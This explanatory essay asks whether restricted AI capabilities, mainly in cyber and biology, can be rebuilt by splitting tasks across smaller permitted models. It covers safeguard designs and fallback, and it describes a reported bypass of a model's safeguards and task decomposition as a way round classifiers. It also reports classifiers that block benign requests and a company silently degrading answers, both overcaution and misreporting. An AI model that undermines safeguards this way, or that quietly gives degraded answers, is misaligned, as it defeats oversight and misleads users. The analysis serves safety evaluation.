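# Can Restricted AI Capabilities Be Rebuilt from Smaller, Unrestricted Models?

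## How AI companies restrict their strongest models

AI companies sell models that range from fast and cheap to slow and very capable, and they restrict some of what the most capable ones can do. A restricted capability is one that a company withholds from the public or gives only to vetted users. The best-known examples are in cybersecurity and biology. Permitted models are those that a person may use without special approval, with whatever safeguards they have. A customer can use several of them together. Could someone split a large task into smaller ones, have permitted models answer them separately (decomposition), and combine the answers into something that a company meant to withhold?

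Whether restricted capabilities can be rebuilt from smaller models depends largely on what the company restricted. Since April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have between them used three methods: withholding a model altogether, selling a model with safeguards that they lift for vetted users, and giving each model in a range safeguards suited to its ability.

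A model tier is one of several models that a company offers at different levels of ability and price. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes three tiers in the GPT‑5.6 generation, named Sol, Terra and Luna, with Sol the most able. For a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, OpenAI charged $30 for Sol, $15 for Terra and $6 for Luna.

Dual use makes the strongest models hard to restrict. The same query can help a security engineer fix a program or help a criminal break into it, and it is often impossible to tell from the wording which of them sent it. Companies therefore rely on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and can block them. A company can pass a blocked request to a less capable model to answer instead of refusing it, which is known as fallback.

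All of this depends on the company controlling the computers that run the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training, and run the model without the developer's supervision. The developer can train such a model to refuse certain requests, but it cannot put a classifier in front of copies that other people run.

The last term, orchestration, means planning, assigning, checking and joining subtasks, whether a person or software does it. Companies now sell it as a feature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable public model for technical work, describes runs in which the model coordinates hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. A subagent is an additional AI worker that handles one piece of the job for the lead model. GPT-5.6 Sol has an "ultra" mode that also uses subagents.

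### Withholding a whole model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. It instead gave access to cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure through a programme called Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported roughly 40 participating organisations a week after the announcement, while TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reported about 150 in June. Anthropic was adding partners over time, which may explain the difference.

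Outsiders cannot use a model withheld in this way for anything, whether an attack or a harmless task such as tidying a spreadsheet. Anyone who wanted to rebuild its abilities would have to use other models for every part of the work, including the initial planning and the final assembly.

In June 2026 the US government twice caused similar restrictions for a short time. On 12 June it placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The public one came back on 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI complied but objected that the process keeps the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders,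 and it planned a general release within weeks.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

The two models covered by the June order were Anthropic's alternative to withholding a model from the public. On 9 June, less than three months after restricting Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model and cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but their safeguards differ. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the practice of extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted.

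Trusted access programmes give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards, and they can be selective about which safeguards they remove. Anthropic's planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. For the public, Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. At launch, it therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A student asking about yeast genetics would probably have received an answer from Opus.

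Anthropic also limited Fable 5's effectiveness, without telling users, on requests about developing frontier language models. Users therefore got worse answers and had no particular reason to distrust them. After loud objections, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the limits visible. The programmer Simon Willison relayed the announcement that flagged requests would from then on openly fall back to Opus 4.8, which lets users know that a weaker model wrote the answer. He welcomed the change but thought it would have been better to drop the category altogether.

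Figures from OpenAI's trusted access programme, Daybreak, show that a classifier is only one way to restrict a model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives vetted defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, the checks that operate around the model. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training for security work. OpenAI found that the public version of Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, Sol under Daybreak Blue to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%.

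Taking away the outer checks thus hardly moved the number. The reason, as OpenAI explained, is that Sol itself still refuses highly dual-use requests when the guardrails are off, and the company had to train another model to reduce those refusals. (The test consisted of especially sensitive requests, so the 2% is a poor guide to how useful Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work.)

Fable 5 leaves outsiders in a very different position than Mythos Preview did. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. The public can therefore use the strongest model for everything the classifiers let through. This includes planning a project, checking a calculation, writing ordinary code or merging ten reports into one, none of which has to involve a restricted subject.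 Someone attempting a decomposition would need weaker models only for the parts the classifiers catch, assuming weaker models can do those parts.

### What happens when a request falls back

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains how the restrictions work for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a pharmacologist asks Opus 5.5 whether a candidate medicine might damage the liver, classifiers check the question and everything else the model reads, such as files, search results and stored memory. An attached document can trigger the classifiers even when the question is innocuous.

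Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers allow requests that look clearly safe and block those that are plainly harmful, as well as ambiguous ones that could serve defence or attack. The classifiers also block some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

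If the pharmacologist's question passes, Opus 5.5 starts to answer, though a classifier can still stop the answer partway. If a classifier flags the question, the software runs it again on a less capable model, which for biology is Opus 5. The pharmacologist sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The less capable model has its own safeguards and may also block the question.

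The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back can trigger the same safeguards again while the original question is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who use the model through its API get no fallback until they set one up.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. This figure counts sessions rather than requests and covers all users, most of whom presumably wanted nothing dangerous. It therefore measures how often the safeguards interfere with use, not the share of dangerous requests they miss. The figure also dates from the first days after launch, and Anthropic has since changed the safeguards. At the end of June, it added a classifier that it acknowledged flagged harmless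 coding and debugging requests more often. It later changed the biology safeguards, which it said substantially reduced how often they refused legitimate requests.

Anthropic ran cybersecurity evaluations on Fable 5 in a mode where flagged requests stopped instead of falling back, and the model made no progress on them. Nobody in those evaluations tried to evade the safeguards. In a separate bug bounty, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief period of testing.

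These results concern what Fable 5 itself will answer. Fallback adds an answer from a second model, which is safe only if that model cannot do the dangerous part. Axios wrote in its launch report that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* similarly says that Opus 5, which took over Fable 5's flagged biology requests, cannot give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5 could. Both claims seem reasonable when a user sends the whole request at once, but they are weaker evidence of safety when the user splits it into pieces.

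The export controls arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case produced code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, since the Amazon report had cost it nearly three weeks of sales. Still, one would expect this result from a wide safety margin, because a classifier that blocks many requests out of caution will block some that weaker models can handle. A user who takes such a request to a weaker model has not recovered a capability that only the stronger one has.

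### Safeguards set to each tier

A company with several tiers also has to decide how closely to guard the lower ones. OpenAI fitted GPT-5.6's safeguards to each model's abilities, although it rated all three tiers (Sol, Terra and Luna) High risk in both cybersecurity and biology. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the release, lists activation classifiers for Sol and Terra but not for Luna. These classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Because they also hinder harmless users, OpenAI lets users easily retry a prompt on a lower-capability model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. This resembles Anthropic's fallback, except that the user makes the switch.

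Anthropic's current models follow a similar rule, most visibly in biology:

| Model | Flagged cybersecurity request | Flagged biology request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | No fallback; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 |

Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to significant risk, so it let Opus 5 handle biology questions. Opus 5.5 was better at biology, and Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable's. Opus 5 will therefore answer some dual-use questions about toxicology or molecular design when a user asks it directly, while the same questions will trigger a classifier on Opus 5.5.

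A lower-tier model can overtake a restricted one within months. In September, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By November, Anthropic's own comparison put Opus 5.5, a tier below Fable and Mythos, ahead of Mythos 5.1. On one cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. The public gets Opus 5.5 with the safeguards on, so the 67.6% score reflects the capability its classifiers have to restrict.

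Under this method, the weaker models answer a wider range of questions than the strongest ones, but less well. The case for giving a tier lighter safeguards rests largely on what that tier can do by itself, so it doesn't account well for someone who combines tiers. OpenAI has come close to conceding this. When it previewed GPT-5.6, it acknowledged that test scores don't capture all the ways people may use a model, including pairing it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

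### The arrangements in December 2026

Both companies now sell their most capable public models with safeguards and run separate programmes for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are still the same underlying model. Subscribers and developers can use Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Most Claude applications redirect flagged cyber requests from Fable 5.2 to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

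OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra, the higher tier, as a model for the hardest projects and Sol as one for everyday work. Paying users have both in ChatGPT Work and Codex. At the developer prices given by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, Astra costs the same as Fable 5.2, and Sol costs a quarter as much.

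Vetted security teams have other routes to restricted capabilities. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the present model, OpenAI planned to open its most advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue members. On 5 November the company added a specialised model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities within a scope researchers set. Teams apply for it through Daybreak.

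A high risk rating no longer keeps a model off the market or applies only to the top tier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive this rating. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the rating means that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI still sells both GPT-6.2 tiers to the public, with what it describes as its strongest safeguards yet.

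## What it means to recover a restricted capability

A user recovers a restricted capability when they use permitted models to complete tasks that the restricted model can do but no permitted model can do alone, with a comparable success rate, cost and level of user skill. Getting round a refusal does not always meet this definition, because a permitted model may already be able to do the task alone, as Claude Haiku 4.5 could with the demonstration code.

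A model works alone when the user gives it the whole task at once, even if the user retries many times. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in twenty has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts, so a patient user can get the answer without dividing the task.

Testers also have to check each model task by task, because a weaker model can pass tasks that a stronger one fails. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice the real problem in a piece of professional work, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47, but they had only 26 in common. A user who always picked the right model for each task would pass 82, again without dividing any task.

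Teams of models can look impressive for the same reason. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) compares the scores of four-model teams with their average member's score and with the share of questions that at least one member got right. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, the average member scored 17.6%, and the teams scored 28% or 36%, depending on the setup. At least one member was right on 47.5% of the questions. Only a team score above 47.5% would have proved that the team answered questions none of its members could. On all five tests, the teams scored lower than the share of questions that at least one member got right.

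What an open-weight model can do "alone" has to include what someone could train it to do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging such a model by what a well-resourced user could extract through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The cost of recovering a capability this way then includes the cost of that training.

Whether a capability has been recovered also depends on what the user could do unaided. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a user who has access to a set of models. On each turn, the user picks a model, gives it a prompt and receives an output. The user wins if an output passes a given test within a fixed number of turns. A user who could already produce a passing output could win by asking any model to copy it, so a win is informative only if the user could not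 have produced the output alone. Similarly, a professional translator who corrects every sentence of a weak model's draft has not shown that the model can translate.

### Full recovery, partial uplift and reliability

Most results will fall somewhere between no gain and full recovery. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, use a formula that fits this case, the "performance gap recovered":

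PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here m is a score, W is the weak model, S is the strong one and F is the weak model after help. For a combination of permitted models, F is the combination, W is its best single member and S is the restricted model. If the best member completes 10% of a set of tasks, the restricted model 80% and the combination 38%, the combination has recovered 0.4 of the gap. A value close to 1 is full recovery, and a value clearly between 0 and 1 is partial uplift. The score should count finished tasks, because otherwise a combination that got 40% of the way through every task and finished none would appear to have recovered much of the gap.

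The starting score can also be misleading. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines uplift as the score with decomposition minus the score when the user asks directly. Models that refused more of the direct questions showed larger uplift because refusals had lowered their starting scores. Some of that uplift therefore came from getting around refusals, as with the code from Haiku, rather than from new ability.

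A combination that works once may not work reliably. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is about 97% (1 − 0.3³), but its chance of succeeding all three times is 34.3% (0.7³). Coding agents in *SWE Atlas* (2026) showed a similar gap, with scores two to three times lower when a model had to succeed on all three tries than when one success was enough.

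Which figure matters depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone solving a sudoku can check each grid and needs only one to be correct, but a correct answer is of little use to someone who gets three conflicting pieces of tax advice and can't tell which is right. Retries also cost money, so a method that needs twenty attempts per success is not comparable to a restricted model that needs one.

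### The argument in five premises

The case that restrictions fail against decomposition rests on five premises:

1. The task divides into parts that are easier than the whole.
2. Permitted models can do every part, and the user or a permitted model can plan the division and join the results.
3. No model refuses a part that the user needs from it.
4. Nobody who could stop the work notices what the parts add up to.
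5. The route beats the alternatives, such as waiting for better open-weight models.

All five conditions must hold for the same plan. If one task divides neatly in one experiment, and no model refuses any part of a different task in another, the two results together do not demonstrate a recovery.

Recovering a restricted capability by combining agents that lack it is at least logically possible. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together when neither can reach it alone. The proof uses only three capabilities and the rule that having both u₁ and u₂ also gives the forbidden capability, f. One agent has u₁, the other has u₂, and neither has f until they combine. The paper's longer example is a travel system that can offer a discounted package only once it has a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote. *Pandora's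 Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) likewise concludes that agents which are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group.

Such proofs show that a company cannot infer the safety of a combination from the safety of its members. They don't show that any particular restricted capability has this structure. In Spera's model, joining also takes no work, because f appears as soon as both ingredients are present. In practice somebody has to do the joining, so the second premise includes it.

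If the first premise fails, the hard part is handling the whole task at once. Withholding the strongest model then works until a permitted model is as capable.

The second premise can fail in several ways. One part may be as hard as the original task. Combining the parts may also need a strong model. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), several runs of a weaker model generally gave better final answers when a stronger model combined them. Tests of single models are a poor guide to how well a combination will work. *Compositional RL* (2026) covers 15 pairings of a group of models with a method of combining them. In 12 of these pairings, a model's individual strength had no significant relationship to its strength in combination. If planning is the only part that permitted models can't do, an expert can still supply the plan. The restriction then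 keeps the capability only from novices, though that may be much of what the company wanted.

Refusing one part of a task stops the user only if they cannot get that part another way, such as by doing it themselves or using an open-weight model. Refusals therefore matter most for parts that are recognisably dangerous and too hard for open-weight models.

If a company notices the attempt and closes the account only after giving the last necessary answer, it has learned something for next time, but the user already has the result. A company can't notice work that a user does with an open-weight model on their own computer.

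When only the fifth premise fails, recovery is possible but nobody has much reason to attempt it. A company that tightened its safeguards against decomposition would inconvenience honest users for little gain in safety, because anyone determined to get the capability would use an easier way.

### Four claims that resemble each other

Several experiments on divided tasks support claims that sound like this argument but concern different things.

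Jones and colleagues mostly studied pairs in which a strong model answers the difficult, harmless-looking parts of a task and a weak model that doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests does the rest. These pairs did far better than either model alone. This arrangement matters for a product like Fable 5, which the public can use for the harmless-looking parts. But the strong model supplies much of the ability, so the result doesn't show whether weaker models could complete the same tasks without it.

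In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model will answer a question in pieces when its safeguards would block the whole question. A smaller model wrote the sub-questions and combined the answers. The larger model may already know the full answer, so success shows that the user got past the safeguard but is weak evidence of whether the same sub-questions would get useful answers from a model without that knowledge. Jones and colleagues included a useful control by also having a single model do all the parts, which separates the effect of dividing a task from the effect of combining models.

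A user can also train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues recovered about 40% of the gap this way. The user no longer needs the strong model after training, but the gain still came from that model's ability.

In the strict form of the claim, weaker models do all the work, including planning the subtasks and combining the results, and none of them has learned from the restricted model for this purpose. Outsiders who wanted Claude Mythos Preview's abilities in April 2026 were in this situation. Evidence for any of the other claims can show that a safeguard doesn't fully block a capability, but only evidence about the strict form bears on whether many weaker models can replace a strong one.

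### Three harmless tests

Adding a long column of figures is about as easy to divide as a task can be. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a version of it to separate planning, which means deciding on the steps, from carrying them out. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Then they named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had no planning to do and no facts to remember. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer. (These models answered without reasoning first. In a related test, GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go.)

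If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets t steps right with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. Splitting the task into smaller jobs does not change this by itself. A model that does each addition with 99% accuracy will get a thousand additions all right about once in 23,000 attempts, whether the user sends them as one job or as a hundred blocks of ten.

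Dividing the task helps because it lets the user check small pieces. If the user runs every addition three times and keeps the majority answer, accuracy per step rises to 99.97% and the chance of a correct total to about 74%. These figures again assume that mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. Sinha and colleagues found that pooling parallel answers from a model helped less than using a larger model. They also found that models make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, so starting a fresh conversation for each block should help.

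A small model with a sensible plan might therefore recover long addition, since the plan is obvious and combining the partial results only takes more addition. But this would be pointless because a spreadsheet adds better, and the argument would fail on its fifth premise.

Finding one irregular entry in a huge ledger is harder, because the ledger may be too long for any model to read at once. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep the long text outside the model. The model writes code to inspect and split the text, then calls itself on the excerpts. They trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model to work this way. It beat its ordinary version by a median of 28% and approached GPT-5, a far stronger model, on three long-text tasks. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GPT-5-mini using this method outperformed GPT-5 without it on difficult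 long-text tests, at a lower cost per query.

That is a harmless case of the strict claim, with only a weaker model involved. However, GPT-5 also improves when it can divide the text. People with access to a restricted model can organise their work too, so a fair test compares the best arrangement of permitted models with the best use of the restricted one. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) also reports that, on texts shorter than about 131,000 tokens, dividing the text often worked less well than asking the model directly.

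Whether a model that sees one page at a time can catch an irregularity depends on the irregularity. A payment dated 31 February has an impossible date, so the model can flag it from that page alone. An invoice paid twice, on page 40 and again on page 9,000, looks normal on both pages. To catch it, the user or the planning model has to think of collecting the invoice numbers and comparing them. If neither does, reading each page more carefully won't help.

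With new theorems, dividing the problem into smaller tasks may be the hard part. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented results from an unreleased model, so the public could not use the capability behind them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model attempted, with full solutions to 63% of the 372. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, which is too little for a swarm of 10,000 agents.

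Could a group of permitted models have found the same proofs? A finished proof can be divided completely into steps small enough to check one at a time, but those steps aren't known until someone finds the proof. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) examines a theorem whose human-written proof takes more than 25 steps and involves five interacting definitions. Little of this structure is apparent from the theorem's statement, and the prover has to invent intermediate results.

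Systems that divide proofs automatically have to guard against bad divisions. The planning instructions in *TCSAlgBench* (2026) forbid the model to assume a result "that is itself the hard part", which would make every remaining piece look easy. The system in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) lists subproblems only after it has approved an overall strategy. Still, *ShannonProver* (2026) cautions that a system often has to attempt the pieces to find out whether a division was good.

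Software such as Lean can check a fully formal proof, which helps a weak team because a user with no mathematical training needs only one successful attempt and will know when they have it. The likely obstacle is planning the proof. A mathematician could supply the plan, but this approach would then need far more skill than typing a problem into OpenAI's model.

### Measuring what answers leak

A user has recovered a restricted capability if they can complete the restricted task, but a company has to decide what to allow before then, usually by looking at a single question and answer. Suppose a company's assistant must not reveal which of eight cities will host a conference. A user asks whether the city is on the coast, whether it has a metro and whether it has hosted the event before. No answer names the city, so a classifier that judges each one separately has little reason to block any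 of them. But if each answer halves the list of possible cities, the user can identify the city after three answers.

Glukhov and colleagues propose measuring how far the answers, taken together, move the user towards the forbidden conclusion. Let q be the forbidden question, a* its correct answer and h everything the user has learned from the model. The user believes a* with probability p(a*|q) beforehand and p(a*|h,q) afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

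IIL = p(a*|h,q) × log [ p(a*|h,q) / p(a*|q) ]

With base-2 logarithms, leakage is measured in bits. The first answer about the conference raises the user's belief in the right city from 1/8 to 1/4, a leakage of 0.25 bits. The total is 1 bit after two answers and 3 bits after three. The logarithm measures the proportional growth in belief, and the factor in front gives more weight to users who end up confident. Because of that factor, a rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although the logarithm is the same for both.

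A company can't know in advance which answers its model will give, so Glukhov and colleagues set the limit on expected leakage, which is an average over the possible answers. A safeguard meets the limit if k answers together leak no more than ε on average, whatever the user asks and whichever beliefs, from a given set, the user starts with.

They then prove a bound on how much several answers can leak in total. If a safeguard limits the leak from each answer to ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for the dependence between them. That term is zero when, for instance, all the answers follow from one fixed fact. In the conference example, a question that halves the list leaks at most 1 bit, so three such questions leak at most 3 bits, and here they leak exactly 3. To keep the total leak from twenty answers within the limit it once set for one, the company would have to cut the limit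 per answer to a twentieth.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that the limit also caps what an honest user can learn when the useful knowledge overlaps with the forbidden kind. For example, a caterer planning the conference menu may have a good reason to ask whether the city is on the coast. The paper draws on privacy research, where the same conflict appears. Removing names from a data set did not protect the people in it, because combinations of other details could still single them out. Differential privacy, a later method, adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single person, but the noise also reduces accuracy.

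Leakage would be hard to measure in a real service, because a company rarely knows what a user believed beforehand, and the same answer leaks more to a novice than to an expert. Glukhov and colleagues could calculate it because they used a small language model as the user and asked multiple-choice questions, so they could read the probability the model gave to each option. Tasks such as writing a large program or proving a theorem have no such list of options. Often the user already knows what they want and only needs the work done, as with the long column of figures. Leakage is therefore a good measure when one model answers a refused question in pieces, but a much weaker one for the strict claim, where the models may have to produce something that none of them knew at the start.

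## Whether hard tasks divide into easier ones

Some tasks are hard only because they have so many simple steps that a model will almost certainly make a mistake somewhere, as with the long column of figures. Other tasks contain a step that a weak model can't do at all, however finely the task is divided. The first premise, that the task divides into parts easier than the whole, is much more likely to hold for long tasks made of simple steps.

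### The arithmetic of steps and votes

If a model gets each step right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 100 steps right is about 37%.

If the user asks for every step three times and keeps the majority answer, all three answers are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority is therefore right with probability

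p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.99, this gives the 99.97% success rate per step from the addition example, and 100 such steps all succeed about 97% of the time. Using 300 answers instead of 100 cuts the failure rate from 63% to 3%.

On a yes-or-no question, voting helps only if the model is right more than half the time. Taking the majority of three independent answers raises accuracy from 60% to about 65%, but lowers it from 40% to about 35%. When there are many possible answers, the correct one only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

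All of this assumes that mistakes are independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical treatment of how unreliable problem-solvers combine, calculates the possible success rates without that assumption. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed could be anywhere from 0% to 99%. It is 99% when the mistakes all fall in the same attempts, for example because the model misreads the instructions in one attempt out of a hundred and makes no other mistakes.

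Voting is less effective when a model's errors are concentrated on particular steps. Imagine a model that gets 99 of the 100 steps right every time and the remaining one wrong every time. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but it always fails the task, and taking a vote over three thousand answers instead of three makes no difference.

### Votes that share mistakes

A common formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth is

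N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always go wrong together). *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws lessons from a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the example of eight attempts by one model with ρ = 0.3. They are worth about 2.6 votes. A natural remedy is to assign the attempts different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, but this did not help in the competition.

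Somebody with access to many permitted models could try combining different ones as a remedy, but different models can still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

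*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had earlier found a similar pattern, with models sharing more of their errors when they were more accurate or came from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues saw little benefit from changing developer, at least among the strongest models. Adding weaker open-weight judges brought in more independent evidence, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

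Even unanimous agreement can therefore be misleading. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges on a panel were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item.

Judging differs from solving, but the results are similar for questions with definite answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, so someone who could recognise the right answer among the models' responses would have scored far higher than any vote.

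### Retrying until an answer passes

A user who can recognise a right answer doesn't need a majority. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. If its success rate is zero, retrying doesn't help.

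*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) shows how much depends on recognizing the correct answer. It tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one attempt was right on 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts, on 98.44%. But the software also had to pick one answer to submit, either by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. With the selection method that improved most from the extra attempts, the share of problems where the submitted answer was right rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

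Most checks can only partly tell right answers from wrong ones, and Aksu's central result covers these cases. If a check accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by β/α. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 19, and a check accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The check multiplies the odds by 18, making them 18 to 19, so more than half of the accepted answers are still wrong.

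Retrying raises the chance that some answer will pass, but not the chance that a passing answer is right. A second check of the same quality would raise the latter to about 94%, provided it didn't miss the same errors as the first. With a proof checker such as Lean, α is zero, so every accepted proof is correct.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on short programming problems. Models wrote at least 50 solutions to each problem, and the solutions that passed the usual tests were then run on a much larger hidden set of tests. The weaker the model, the more often its passing solutions were wrong. Some models' passing solutions were wrong so often that no number of retries would have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strong model in the comparison.

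The models are old now, but the reasoning also applies to newer ones. If a strong model's first answer is right more often than a weak model's answers that pass the check, only a better check or a better model will close the gap.

### A million steps, and fewer than two hundred

Early research gave reason to doubt that models could combine steps well. As *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) recounts, Press and colleagues studied in 2022 how often a model could answer each part of a question but not the whole, which they called the compositionality gap. For example, "Which castle is in the city where this band was formed?" requires one fact about the band and another about the city. The gap did not shrink in larger versions of GPT-3, which improved faster at single facts than at combining them.

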